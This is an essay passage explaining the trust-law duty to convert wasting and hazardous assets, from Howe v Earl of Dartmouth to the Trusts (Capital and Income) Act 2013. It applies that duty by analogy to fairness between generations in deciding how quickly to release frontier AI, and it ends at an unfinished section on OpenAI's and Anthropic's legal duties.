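# The trustee's duty to convert wasting and hazardous assets, applied to risky AI deployment

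## What is the duty to convert, and which assets does it cover?

The duty to convert is a rule of trust law that requires a trustee to sell certain assets and reinvest the proceeds. A trustee holds property and must manage it for other people, the beneficiaries. The duty arises when one beneficiary benefits from the trust now and another will later, and an asset pays the first well but uses up or endangers what the second is due to receive. English judges developed the rule in the nineteenth century from an 1802 decision, *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth*, and Canadian courts adopted it. The UK Parliament has since abolished it for new trusts in England and Wales.

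Suppose a man dies and leaves everything he owns to a trustee, who must pay the income to his widow for her life and then hand over the fund to his children. *Leaseholds and the Rule in Howe v. The Earl of Dartmouth* (1932) gives this kind of gift as a very common example. The widow is the life tenant, the beneficiary entitled to the income for life. The children are the remaindermen, who receive the capital when her interest ends. Capital (principal in American texts) is the fund itself, and income is what the fund earns. The line between them is usually easy to see. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives rent and bank interest as examples of income in its consultation paper *Capital and Income in Trusts* (2004).

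Now suppose the whole fund is the lease of a shop with ten years to run, and the trustee sublets the shop at a profit of £10,000 a year. Rent is income, so the widow takes all of it. If she lives for ten years, she will have received £100,000 and the lease will have expired, so the children will get nothing, even though the will gives them the capital and the trustee has not lost or stolen any money. If she dies after three years, they get a lease with seven years left, so the value of the husband's gift to his children depends on when their mother dies.

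If the trustee instead sells the lease at the start, a buyer would pay about £81,100 for the ten yearly payments of £10,000, at an interest rate of 4 per cent. The trustee invests that sum at the same rate, so the widow receives about £3,240 a year for life and the children receive £81,100 whenever she dies. For the first ten years she receives much less than the lease would have paid her, but from the eleventh year she still has an income, when the lease would have paid nothing.

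She must accept this because the trustee has a duty of impartiality, also called the even hand, to give due regard to every beneficiary's interest. Lord Justice Cotton said in 1886, in a passage the Law Commission quotes, that trustees must preserve the money for those who will take the capital and invest it so that those who enjoy the income have a reasonable one. CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a casebook chapter built around a New Jersey judgment of 1945, gives an American version. The judge relied on the Restatement of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. Under the Restatement, a trustee owes the income beneficiary no duty to endanger the principal for a large income, but must not sacrifice income to make the principal grow. The widow therefore also has a claim, against assets that pay her too little.

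### Howe v Earl of Dartmouth

The 1802 dispute concerned a will that left personal property (roughly, everything except freehold land) to one person for life, the life tenant, and then to others. The estate included annuities (rights to a yearly payment), which were wasting assets because they lost value as they paid out and the payments would one day stop. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, ordered that the property be converted into "the 3 per cents", government bonds that paid 3 per cent a year, and limited the life tenant to the income the property would produce in those bonds. If the estate held a loan secured on land, however, the court would first inquire whether a sale would benefit all the parties.

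His reasons are hard to find. *Commentary on the Rules of Conversion of Trust Funds*, a note in a Canadian law school's journal, traces the whole principle to one short clause in the judgment, which says that the advantage, if any, "ought not to accrue to the tenant for life". It also argues that later courts stretched the case well beyond its proper use.

Still, the clause makes good sense, because the advantage comes out of the fund's capital. The shop lease, for example, is worth about £81,100 at the start, and 4 per cent of that is £3,240. So of the first £10,000 that the widow receives, only £3,240 is a return on the fund, and the other £6,760 is capital being paid back. The capital share rises every year, reaching about £9,600 of her £10,000 by the tenth. A life tenant who takes every payment from a wasting asset is therefore spending the remainderman's property as if it were income,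 perhaps without knowing it. Lord Eldon's order stopped this by giving her only what a lasting investment would earn.

Later judges gave the rule what sounds like a different basis, the presumed intention of the testator (the person who made the will). In *Re Van Straubenzee* (1901), as the Law Commission reports it, Mr Justice Cozens-Hardy said the presumption was that the successive beneficiaries should "enjoy the same thing". A man who leaves the bulk of his estate to his wife and then to his children has described a single gift for them to enjoy in turn. If the estate includes a lease that expires during the wife's lifetime, the children get nothing from it and so have not enjoyed the same thing. Lord Justice Farwell reasoned similarly in *Re Wareham* (1912). Counsel had said that some of the estate's leases were short, so the life tenant would probably use them up in her own lifetime,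 and Farwell replied that the rule existed to prevent exactly this.

### Wasting, hazardous, unauthorised

Writers disagree on how to state the rule. *Leaseholds and the Rule in Howe v. The Earl of Dartmouth* describes a duty to sell whatever is "of a wasting or hazardous nature". Scane (1984), in *Policing Investment Decisions of Trustees in Trusts for Successive Beneficiaries*, treats *Howe* as strictly an authority on unauthorised assets. The Law Commission combines the two, referring to unauthorised investments of a wasting or hazardous nature. An asset can be wasting, hazardous or unauthorised without being either of the others.

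An asset is wasting if its receipts will end, as with a lease or a patent. The expiry date is in the document, so nobody has to forecast anything, and the remainderman is certain to suffer a loss if the life tenant lives long enough.

A hazardous asset may never produce a loss. Suppose the trustee holds an unsecured loan to a trading company, which pays 12 per cent a year and has one chance in twenty each year of failing and repaying nothing. After twenty years, the chance that it has failed is about 64 per cent. The widow also bears some risk, because her income stops if the company fails, but she will have collected her 12 per cent until then. The company pays that high rate because the lender might lose the capital, which belongs to the children. Scane explains why this problem is peculiar to trusts. A person who invests for himself may accept an expected loss later in return for a high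 income now, and he bears both. When a trust has successive beneficiaries, the same choice can give the return to one person and the loss to another.

An unauthorised asset is one outside the classes of investment that statute or the terms of the trust allow the trustee to hold. If a trustee may hold only government bonds, shares in a sound old brewery are unauthorised, even though they are neither running out nor especially risky. According to *Commentary on the Rules of Conversion of Trust Funds*, Lord Eldon doubted what to do with a safe security of an unauthorised kind, and he settled the doubt by treating every security as converted. A century later, in *Slade v Chaine* (1908), Cozens-Hardy described the rule as one about property that is "wearing out". The *Commentary* adds that the courts of that period regarded every investment other than Consols (British government bonds without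 a repayment date) as wearing out. In practice, then, the list of permitted investments determined whether an asset counted as wearing out.

Conversely, Mr Justice Vaisey held in *Re Gough* (1957), which the Law Commission cites for the point, that the rule did not apply to an authorised investment, even if it was wasting or hazardous. This seems odd, because the children lose just as much when a lease on the list expires as when a lease off the list does. Scane gives a practical explanation: a trustee who may put trust money into a certain kind of asset has no reason to sell it and buy it back. There is also a historical explanation. The list of authorised investments was very short in the early nineteenth century, and people believed the assets on it were fair to both beneficiaries, so a place on the list was decent evidence that an asset kept the balance between them.

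That evidence became worthless as the list of authorised investments grew. Under the Trustee Act 2000, English trustees may make any kind of investment that an outright owner could make, with separate provisions for land. Almost everything is now authorised, and the Law Commission concluded that the old assumption of balance no longer held. While the rule still applied to new trusts, the person creating a trust could make it cover more assets again by limiting the trust to a narrow list of investments.

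Scane had already argued that courts were reading "authorised" too generously. In his view, an investment must be prudent as well as belong to a permitted class, and prudence in a trust with successive beneficiaries includes a fair balance between them. He applied this test to the portfolio as a whole. A well-secured mortgage may be proper if other assets in the fund can grow, but improper if everything else is also debt, because inflation will then reduce the real value of the capital. He found support in *Re Lauer and Stekl*, where Canadian appeal courts gave a life tenant relief although the will let the trustees invest as they saw fit. That support is indirect, since by his own account the judges never gave this as their ground. He also conceded that a judge looking for an imprudent mix would be searching for something very amorphous. But his reading does reconnect "authorised" with the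 fairness that the short list once secured.

### What the rule left out

Even at its height, the rule covered only residuary personal property that passed by will. The residue is what remains of an estate after the executors have paid the debts and handed over any items the will leaves to particular people. English law counts a lease as personal property, so the shop falls within the rule. The exclusions show how far the rule rested on fairness between the beneficiaries and how far on a guess about what the giver wanted.

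Suppose the husband had instead left "my lease of the shop to my wife for life, and then to my children." Lawyers call this a specific gift. The lease still has ten years to run and the children still end up with nothing, but the trustee has no duty to sell. Presumed intention explains the difference, since the husband named the thing he wanted them to have and presumably knew that leases end. Fairness cannot explain it, because the outcome for the children is the same in both cases.

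In *Re Van Straubenzee*, the court held that the rule also did not apply to settlements made by deed during a person's lifetime. Sir John Romilly, the Master of the Rolls, had earlier tied the rule to property that happens to be in a particular state of investment when the testator dies. This limit too seems to rest on intention, because a living settlor (the person who sets up a trust) chooses which assets to transfer, whereas a testator's residue is whatever he happened to own. The Law Commission was not persuaded that the choice of an asset reveals so much. A settlor may put shares into a trust hoping that they will provide a fair balance between both beneficiaries, and may expect the trustee to sell them if they stop doing so. The Commission argued that it is unrealistic to suppose that he foresaw and accepted every way in which the balance could fail.

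A testator could also exclude the rule through the wording of his will. It was enough to give the trustee a power to postpone the sale or a power to retain, which is permission to keep an asset that the trustee would otherwise have to sell. In *Gray v Siggers* (1880), such wording settled the matter even though counsel pressed the point that some of the estate's leases were very short. Vice-Chancellor Malins had found clear evidence in the will that the testator did not want the rule to apply, so he answered that he could not consider the length of the leases, which would have been his starting point if his only concern had been fairness to the remaindermen.

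So far the testator's intention seems to decide the matter. But where the will was silent, the courts presumed equal enjoyment and ordered a sale, and *Re Wareham* confirmed that the rule applied unless the will showed a contrary wish. If judges had been guessing at what husbands want, they might well have guessed that most care more for a widow they know than for descendants they may never meet. An American judge reasoned this way in *McCracken v. Gulick*, which the New Jersey court quotes in CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*. He thought no testator is likely to want the person he provides for first to go short so that money can pile up for people "whom he often has never seen". The presumption of equal enjoyment therefore looks more like an idea of fairness that the courts attributed to any testator who had not said otherwise than like a finding about what testators want.

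The exclusion of land fits neither explanation well. Lord Eldon excluded land because every gift of it in a will was necessarily specific, which was a respectable argument from intention in 1802. Land has been able to form part of the residue since the Wills Act 1837, so that reason no longer applies, but the exclusion remained.

In *Lottman v Stanford*, a Canadian case about land that produced too little income, a majority of the Ontario Court of Appeal reversed the court below in 1978 and held that the rule obliged the trustees to convert the land. The Law Commission reports that Madam Justice Wilson said land was not "the sacred cow" in Canada that it was in England, and saw no ground in modern social conditions for treating it differently from other property. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the exclusion of land in 1980. Mr Justice McIntyre reasoned that judges should not alter the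 scope of so old a rule, because doing so would amount to legislation. Smith (1981), in *Does the Trustee's Duty of Impartiality Extend to Real Property?*, rejected this and argued that social and economic change justified extending the rule without a statute. He added that where trustees have a power to sell land, the general duty of impartiality may sometimes lead to the same result. Smith and Wilson seem to have the stronger argument on the merits, since the Supreme Court's ground concerned who may change the law and does not show that a remainderman or life tenant suffers less when the unsuitable asset is land.

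So fairness seems to have determined what the rule required, and the giver's intention decided whether it applied. In an ordinary trust, a court rarely needs to separate the two, because there is always a giver whose document it can read.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, can be compared to the hazardous loan. People alive now would receive most of the early benefits of releasing such systems quickly, perhaps in medicine or in cheaper goods and services. If a release did permanent damage, part of the loss would fall on people who come later, who had no say in the decision and may have received little of the early benefit. But nobody left the world to the living and their descendants by a will, so a duty based only on presumed intention would not apply. Only the part of the rule based on fairness could carry over.

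## Why did lawmakers drop the rule, and does their reason cover catastrophic risk?

Parliament abolished the duty to convert for new trusts in England and Wales because few trustees were applying it and the investments it required had become a poor protection for the remainderman. Parliament kept the principle that a trustee must be fair to both beneficiaries.

### Inflation and company shares

Trustees who followed the rule sold the risky asset and typically bought government stock, whose fixed payments buy less as prices rise. Suppose a trustee sells railway shares for £100,000 and buys stock that the government will repay at £100,000 in thirty years. If prices rise by 5 per cent a year, the children's £100,000 will buy only what about £23,000 bought at the start. The children will have lost more than three-quarters of the real value of their capital, even though the trustee obeyed the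 rule and the government paid in full.

Shares can do better because a company can raise its prices, so its profits and share value may rise with inflation. The Law Commission reported in 2004 that, despite a recent fall in the market, shares were now considered the best way to preserve or increase capital in the long term, a reversal of the nineteenth-century view. Shareholders accept a lower income in exchange for this protection, and dividends had for many years been lower than the interest on medium-dated government stock. A trustee who moved a fund from shares into government stock would therefore have raised the widow's income and exposed the children's capital to inflation, although the rule was meant to protect that capital.

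Parliament changed its mind more slowly than investors did. The Trustee Investments Act 1961 still listed the permitted investments and required trustees to divide the fund into two parts to limit risk. Lawyers thought these rules so rigid that they routinely excluded the Act when they drafted trusts. The Trustee Act 2000, in force from February 2001, abolished the list and authorised almost every investment, so the duty to convert then applied to very little.

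Lawmakers replaced the list with duties about how trustees choose investments. Trustees must use reasonable care and skill, and consider whether each investment suits the trust and whether the fund is diverse enough. They must also take advice unless they reasonably think it unnecessary, and review the investments from time to time.

### What the 2013 Act removed

While the Trustee Bill was going through Parliament, the Lord Chancellor admitted that the law on dividing receipts between income and capital was in "some disarray" and asked the Law Commission to look at it. The Commission found that the calculations were complex and usually concerned small sums, so their cost was often hard to justify. Well-drafted trusts excluded the rules, which usually applied only by accident. Most trustees without professional advice had probably never heard of them.

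These complaints are mostly about the arithmetic of sharing income while a trustee waits to sell. The Law Commission's final report of 2009 made a different argument against the duty to sell itself. A trustee now has to choose a balanced portfolio, and a wasting or hazardous investment may have a place in it. W. A. Lee, whom the Commission consulted, said that the old rule "epitomised the investment-by-investment, list bound approach to trust investing". Everyone who responded on this point supported abolition. The Commission also thought that the periodic review under the Trustee Act served a similar function to the duty to convert.

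The duty to review is comparable to the old rule but a good deal weaker. The old rule required the trustee of the shop lease to sell it, whereas the Trustee Act only requires him to consider whether to sell. As long as he takes the relevant matters into account, he decides how much weight to give each. The Commission itself says that a court will interfere with that weighing only if he has acted capriciously.

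The Commission had planned to fill this gap by giving trustees a power of allocation, which would have let them treat a receipt as income or as capital to keep the balance fair. A trustee who kept the shop lease could then have credited £6,760 of the first year's £10,000 to the children. HMRC, the UK tax authority, considered that trusts with such a power would lose their favourable tax treatment, so the Commission dropped the proposal. It still recommended abolishing the old rules, though it conceded that their principle was sound and that removing them without a replacement might sometimes cause unfairness. Tax policy therefore left the remainderman without a substitute for the protection he lost, although nobody had shown that he no longer needed one.

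The UK Parliament passed the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* through the procedure for uncontroversial Law Commission bills. Section 1 removes the duty to sell and the companion rule that fixed the life tenant's income until the sale. It also removes two other judge-made rules for sharing particular receipts and debts, and the statutory rule that treated income as building up from day to day.

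All this applies only to trusts created or arising on or after 1 October 2013, the date that HMRC's *Legal background to trusts and estates* gives. Older trusts keep the old rules unless their terms exclude them. In a new trust, trustees have the power to sell anything they would once have had a duty to sell, and a testator can restore the old rule by naming it in the will.

The Ministry of Justice's explanatory notes to the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* justify replacing the duty with a power on the ground that an immediate sale would sometimes be unwise. They also confirm that the duty of impartiality remains part of the general law. A trustee who keeps a ten-year lease without considering the children is therefore still in breach of duty. But the courts have very rarely had to decide what counts as a fair balance, and the Law Commission proposed that Parliament not list the relevant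 factors, in case trustees considered nothing else.

### The American route

American law reached a similar result by changing the definition of prudence. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), a Massachusetts court told trustees to observe how prudent people manage their own affairs, considering both the probable income and the safety of the capital. According to Begleiter's *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, the fundamentals of this "prudent man" rule changed little until 1990. The American Law Institute then rewrote it in response to criticism, and in 1994 the Uniform Law Commissioners, who draft model statutes for the states, issued the Uniform Prudent Investor Act.

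According to an article from the law firm Wiggin and Dana, one criticism of the older rule was that it focused on the principal's nominal value and neglected the purchasing power lost to inflation. Another was that courts judged each asset in isolation, which discouraged trustees from buying assets that might grow but paid no income.

The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), a bill to adopt the model statute, reprints the drafters' official comments, which give their reasons. Under the statute, a court must assess a trustee's decision about an asset "in the context of the trust portfolio as a whole". No kind of property is imprudent in itself, so the trustee may invest in anything that fits a sensible overall strategy. The drafters point out that shares had once seemed too risky for trusts, while the long-term bond, once thought ideal, turned out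 to carry an inflation risk nobody had anticipated. Utah Code's *Standard of care* (2025) contains the same portfolio test, so American legislators still write the rule this way.

The drafters in effect kept the duty of conversion in American law but dropped the fixed categories that used to trigger it. Within a reasonable time of taking over a trust, the trustee must review its assets, decide which to keep and act on the decision. The duty also covers investments that were proper when the trustee bought them but have since become improper. Suitability depends on the trust. For example, the comments say that a trust for an elderly widow of modest means can tolerate less risk than one that is building up money for a rich young heir.

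### What diversification can and cannot do

The portfolio test depends on the following arithmetic. Suppose a trustee spreads a fund equally over a hundred holdings, and each has a 2 per cent chance every year of becoming worthless, independently of the others. On average two will fail each year, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 1.4. Each holding is 1 per cent of the fund, so the average loss is 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The chance that more than five holdings fail in the same year is about 1.5 per cent, and the chance that all hundred fail is effectively zero.

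Now suppose the trustee puts the whole fund into one of these holdings. The expected loss is still 2 per cent a year, but the standard deviation is 14 per cent, because in any year the fund loses either nothing or everything. The probability that it is intact after 35 years is 0.98^35, or about 49 per cent.

Even over a long period, the average outcome doesn't show this difference. If every surviving holding grows by 5 per cent a year and the trustee redivides the fund equally each year, the hundred holdings will multiply it by about 2.7 on average over 35 years, and almost always by between 2 and 3.5. The single holding also averages about 2.7, but the children will inherit either 5.5 times the original fund if it survives or, with a 51 per cent chance, nothing.

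In their comments, the drafters call the extra risk of owning too few assets "uncompensated". An investor can demand a higher return for holding a risky new company, but not for failing to diversify. Diversification works because holdings do not all fall together. During the Arab oil embargo of 1973, for example, shares in international oil companies fell while those in American oil producers and coal companies rose. Diversification helps less when holdings tend to fail together. If the failures in the example had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation for the hundred holdings would rise from 1.4 to about 4.6 per cent, and no number of extra holdings could bring it below 4.4.

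Diversification does not protect a trust against an asset that can destroy the others. Suppose the trust owns a hundred uninsured houses in one closely built street, and lets one of them at a high rent to a firework maker. The workshop is 1 per cent of the fund, but each year it has a 2 per cent chance of burning down the whole street. The chance that the street survives 35 years is again 49 per cent, the same as if the workshop were the whole fund.

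The Law Commission's argument for keeping a hazardous asset alongside other holdings does not apply to the workshop, because it assumes that the other holdings will still be there after a loss. The Commission noted a related limit elsewhere in its 2009 report. It said that paying the life tenant a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year would be wholly unsuitable for a trust with a single asset, such as a farm.

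A trustee who applied the American test properly would end the firework maker's tenancy, as he would have under the old rule. Under the Restatement passage quoted in the comments, an asset's riskiness depends on "its anticipated effect on the particular trust's portfolio", and here the effect could be ruin. But a trustee might wrongly assume that a holding worth 1 per cent of the fund can reduce the fund by at most 1 per cent. To discover the mistake, he has to examine what the workshop stores and how far a fire would spread. The old habit of scrutinising each asset separately is therefore still useful for assets of this kind.

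### Is frontier AI more like shares or the workshop?

People who favour fast deployment (releasing frontier AI as soon as it is useful, before anyone understands or controls its worst risks) can point to the history of shares. A cautious Victorian lawyer would have told the trustee to sell his shares and buy government stock. If the modern view of shares is right, that advice would in the long run have hurt the children it was meant to protect. Delaying AI may hurt later generations in the same way. They are already exposed to epidemics and wars, and advanced AI might reduce those dangers. If it would, a steward (whoever controls the release of frontier AI and claims to act for humanity) would harm them by waiting.

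This argument is right that delay has its own risks, which a steward has to count. But showing that AI is good for later generations is not enough, because they could instead have safer AI that arrived later.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that without advanced AI the world has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a loss that ruins later generations, and that ten years of AI deployment would cut this to 0.1 per cent from then on. If fast deployment adds a 2 per cent yearly risk during those ten years, the chance of avoiding such a loss for a century is about 71 per cent, against 61 per cent with no AI at all. If the steward instead waits ten years and then deploys at an added risk of only 0.5 per cent a year, the chance is 79 per cent. Both schedules protect the remainderman better than no AI would, but waiting is safer. That changes once the yearly risk without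 AI exceeds about 1.6 per cent, because ten more years of exposure to it then add more risk than the safer deployment removes.

So evidence that the world without AI is very dangerous, and that AI would soon make it safer, would favour fast deployment. The case for waiting is stronger the more a delay would reduce risk, and disappears if a delay would not reduce it at all.

The history of shares also differs from the AI case in how investors learned that shares were suitable. They watched many companies over many years, including plenty that failed. Shareholders in a failed company lost what they had put in, but other companies carried on, so a diversified investor could bear the loss and learn from it.

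Years without a failure are much weaker evidence of safety when the first failure could also be the last. Suppose a steward has released powerful systems for ten years without a catastrophe. This was certain to happen if the yearly risk is zero, but there was still an 82 per cent chance of it if the yearly risk is 2 per cent, so the record is little help in telling the two risks apart. Watching a hundred independent holdings for ten years provides far more evidence, because if each had a 2 per cent yearly risk, the chance of seeing no failures would be about two in a billion.

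A steward would therefore learn more from how AI systems fail than from the absence of a disaster so far. If failures affect only the user or firm where they occur, have unrelated causes, and do damage that people can repair, AI resembles a portfolio of shares, and releasing it quickly and learning from mistakes may be reasonable. If thousands of services run on copies of one model, a single flaw could appear in all of them, and counting the services would greatly overstate how well the risk is spread. Failures that get past the barriers meant to contain them would be even more worrying, even if they had done little damage so far, because they suggest that a more serious failure could also spread. The trust analogy cannot establish whether AI could cause a catastrophic loss.

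If an AI system could cause a catastrophe, the steward would have to examine it before releasing it, because the law usually corrects trustees after they make a mistake, and that would be too late. In *Re Pauling's Settlement Trusts (No. 2)*, Mr Justice Wilberforce said that if new trustees were seen to favour one side, it "would not be a difficult matter to bring them to account". He could say so because a trustee's mistakes ordinarily leave a beneficiary who is able to sue and assets to compensate him.

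## If an AI steward were a trustee, what would be the capital, the income and the beneficiaries?

In the example of the firework maker's workshop, the street is the capital, the rent is the income and the family are the beneficiaries. If fast deployment of frontier AI is like the workshop, it is still unclear what corresponds to the other three.

Answering this question requires combining separate literatures. The duty to convert comes from the law of family trusts. Environmental lawyers have described the planet as a fund that each generation holds for the next. Other writers have applied trustees' duties to AI. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, discuss both impartiality and the prudent investor rule, but their subject is how to design a system that is loyal to the people it serves, which is a different problem from whether to release a technology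 that could harm people born later.

### Four candidates for the capital

Suppose a company could release a system that would double the company's value from $800 billion to $1,600 billion, but with a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation. Whether a trustee should approve the release depends on which fund they are protecting.

The most literal candidate for the capital is the AI systems themselves, or shares in the company that owns them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the nonprofit that controls OpenAI had interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. A trustee who cared only about such a holding would approve the release, since the expected value of the company afterwards is 0.99 × $1,600 billion, or $1,584 billion. This calculation treats the end of civilisation the same way as a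 bankruptcy. The trustee might also sell some of the shares to diversify. That would protect the fund from a fall in the share price, but it would only transfer the shares to a buyer and leave the danger to everyone else unchanged.

If the OpenAI Foundation's shares were the capital, people alive now would have more reason to complain than later generations. The Foundation made grants of about $41 million in 2025, which is 0.025 per cent of what it held at the end of the year, although the comparison is a little unfair because the restructuring that gave it the stake took place only that October.

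A second candidate for the capital is the stock of skills, institutions and knowledge that each generation inherits. For this capital, catastrophe matters less than years of ordinary use. If doctors stop learning to diagnose because a system does it for them, their successors inherit less of the skill, and AI looks more like the ten-year lease than the risky loan. But people can replace much of this capital. Most sailors can no longer navigate by the stars, and few are worse off. Since a trustee may sell one asset to buy another, a critic of AI would have to show that later generations lose more than they gain.

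If the capital is humanity's survival and long-run prospects, the doubling of the company's value is irrelevant. The trustee would approve the release only if it reduced other dangers by more than the 1 per cent it adds.

The last candidate is humanity's ability to correct its mistakes. Here the answer depends on details that the example leaves out, such as whether the company could withdraw the system if it turned out badly, and whether hospitals and power grids would soon depend on it so heavily that nobody dared switch it off. A release with no risk of extinction could still do badly on this test. For instance, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

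The capital is best read mainly as humanity's survival together with its ability to correct mistakes. The other two candidates, skills and shares, depend on these, since they are no use to people who never exist and not much use to people who have no say in how to apply them. A steward also cannot replace survival or the ability to correct mistakes. A trustee can sell a brewery and buy railway stock because both have a price, but no amount of medicine or wealth would restore a future that humanity had lost.

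This reading also requires few guesses about what later people will want. Gaba (2003), in *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust*, points out that nobody alive knows their preferences. But whatever they want, they will need to be alive to get it and able to change what they dislike. Protecting survival alone would not be enough, because a steward who only counted survivors would record no loss if people lived for centuries under a government that had used AI to make itself impossible to remove.

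The choice has drawbacks, however. Nobody can put a price on survival, so a steward cannot work out the equivalent of the £3,240 that the widow may spend and the £6,760 that belongs to the children. Also, no company owns humanity's prospects as a trustee owns a fund. A company has power over them, much as the trustee in the example has power over the whole street when he chooses a tenant for one house.

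### What counts as income

The income would most naturally be what people get from using AI, such as treatments, discoveries and cheaper services. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, lists life sciences and curing diseases among its first priorities.

Some of these benefits are capital, because a treatment discovered in 2030 will still work in 2130. Fast deployment makes such a treatment available sooner. Suppose it brings a cancer treatment in 2030 instead of 2040, and the treatment saves 100,000 adults a year. The extra ten years of treatment save a million people, nearly all of them alive today. Someone who falls ill in 2130 gets the same treatment either way. The income from speed therefore goes mainly to the life tenant, unless the early discovery also speeds up later discoveries, in which case later people share in the gain.

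Developers' revenue is the other candidate for the income. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), an account of the company's filing for its public share sale. But revenue is a poor measure of what the living receive. A patient who pays $100 for advice worth $1,000 to her gains $900 that appears in no company's accounts. If revenue were the income, the life tenants would be the investors, who are a small part of the people alive now.

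Revenue is more like a trustee's pay. Trustees may take reasonable compensation from the trust, as Gaba notes, but they must put the beneficiaries' interests before their own. A steward who earns more by releasing a system sooner has a conflict of interest, whether or not he is fair between generations. Benthall and Shekman explain that impartiality allows a fiduciary to treat beneficiaries unequally, provided that self-interest and favouritism do not influence how he balances their interests. Calling revenue "income" would hide the conflict by making the steward's own gain look like a benefit to the people he serves.

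### Generations as successive beneficiaries

Edith Brown Weiss, an American scholar of international law, gave the best-known argument for treating generations as beneficiaries in turn. In *The Planetary Trust* (1984) and a later book, she argued that each generation receives a natural and cultural legacy in trust from earlier generations and holds it in trust for later ones. From the trust's purpose, which is to sustain the welfare of future generations, she derived duties to conserve their options, by preserving biological and cultural diversity and scarce resources, and to pass on an environment no worse than the one received. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, a more recent restatement, argues that business and finance must also consider the future when they make decisions.

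In its 2025 advisory opinion on states' obligations over climate change, the International Court of Justice recognised fairness between generations as a principle for interpreting international law, according to *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (2025). Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, takes his title from a phrase in the opinion and argues that it supports his earlier theory of sovereigns as trustees. The opinion concerns states and the climate, so it does not make AI companies trustees.

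The widow's children eventually own the family trust's fund outright and may spend it, but no generation ever does in Brown Weiss's planetary trust. Each generation is the remainderman of the one before it and the life tenant for the next. She also calls it an *inter vivos* trust, one that people set up while they are alive. On that description, the English duty to convert would not strictly have applied, because it covered only wills.

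Gaba, an American law professor, raised the more basic objection that people can have moral obligations without being trustees. He has obligations to his dog, for example, but does not hold his assets in trust for it. A trust is distinct because a settlor intentionally created it and set its terms, and it is not obvious that anyone did this for the planet. Some people would name God as the settlor, and Brown Weiss relied on an implied declaration by each generation. Gaba replied that the duty would then come from the theology or the agreement, and that the trust would add nothing to it.

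Without a settlor, the trust also has no terms to define what the trustee must do. A writer can supply a purpose, as Brown Weiss did, but Gaba thought this made the argument circular, because the rights of future people come from the trust and the purpose of the trust is to protect those rights. This objection seems to defeat the planetary trust as an argument that living people owe something to later ones.

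Gaba went further, claiming that trust law gives almost no guidance even if a trust exists. Trustees may sell or alter the assets and must usually make them productive, so a generation that burns its oil to build up an economy may only be exchanging one form of wealth for another. Living people are beneficiaries as well as trustees, so they may take a share. In his view, the duty to give "due regard" to the other beneficiaries is too vague to stop them.

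This part of his argument is weaker. He says that a trustee with a wasting asset such as an oil reserve must either sell it or spread its value over the beneficiaries. That rule gives real guidance, because it forbids the present generation to burn the oil and spend all the proceeds on itself. His point about exchanging assets also assumes that the trustee can get something of similar value in return, but nothing of similar value could replace survival. And the overlap between trustee and beneficiary is smaller with AI than with the planet, because a few directors decide on a release and billions of other people have no say in it.

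The best reply to Gaba is to concede that there is no trust and use the duty to convert only as a model of fairness, which does not need a settlor. Property law already has a related rule that can bind people who are not trustees. This rule, the doctrine of waste, stops a tenant for life from using up land before the next holder takes it. Lifshitz, Gilboa and Kaplan (2023), in *The Future of Property*, propose extending it to protect holders in the distant future.

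Treating an AI steward as a trustee leads to different decisions from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a release would bring people alive now a benefit of 10 and carry a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 100 to later people. The expected loss is 5, so a cost-benefit analyst would approve the release for its net gain of 5. A trustee who treats both groups impartially would notice that people alive now gain 10 while later people lose 5 on average. Before agreeing, he would want to reduce the risk or pass on enough of the benefit to later people to make up for it.

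The trust model cannot establish that living people owe later people anything. That duty needs another basis, perhaps the ordinary principle that people should not endanger others for their own gain. Gaba accepts that duties to the future can rest on principles of this kind. Someone who rejects all such principles has no reason to be persuaded by the comparison with a trust.

### Duties to people whose existence depends on the choice

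A steward's choice also affects which people will be born. A particular person exists only because her parents conceived her when they did, and a technology that changes work, travel and health would change when almost everyone conceives their children. Suppose Anna lives in 2150, in a world badly damaged by fast deployment. If the steward had waited, other couples would have met and had other children, and Anna would never have existed. If her life is still worth living, it is hard to say that the steward made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit gave the classic account of it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

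The problem defeats the version of the duty under which a steward wrongs each later person by leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Almost nobody in 2150 could make that complaint, though children who are already alive can.

Trust law does not depend on that version. A testator can leave his capital to "my grandchildren" before any are born, and the trustee then has duties to whoever comes to belong to that class. Suppose the trustee puts the fund into a reckless loan, and the widow spends the high interest on sending her son to study abroad, where he meets his future wife. Their daughter exists only because of the trustee's breach. If the loan then fails, a court would be unlikely to accept as a defence that she owes her existence to the breach. Her claim is that the fund she had a right to is gone, and she does not have to show that she would have been better off if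 the trustee had obeyed the rule.

This reply only partly works for AI. The granddaughter has a right to the fund because a testator gave it to her class, but nobody gave the world to the people of 2150. Gaba's difficulty therefore still applies, and someone has to show why later people, whoever they are, have a claim to intact capital. A steward might reason instead that if about the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if they live in a ruined world, whoever they turn out to be. This seems right, but it is a judgment about which outcome is better, so it supports a duty *concerning* later people more clearly than a duty *to* them.

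Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made a similar distinction in *Neubauer* (2021), a case about climate policy. It held that future generations do not yet have fundamental rights, but that the state's duty of protection extends to them. An AI steward could have a serious duty of the same kind even if no remainderman had a right against it.

Extinction is the hardest case because, if it came soon after a release, there would be no later generations to be the remaindermen. The objection to it would then rest on the deaths of people alive at the time, who have their own stake in the capital, and on the value of the lives that never began. This is another reason to count the ability to correct mistakes as part of the capital. If people survive but lose that ability, there will be remaindermen, and they will inherit a world they cannot repair.

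### What OpenAI and Anthropic legally owe, and to whom

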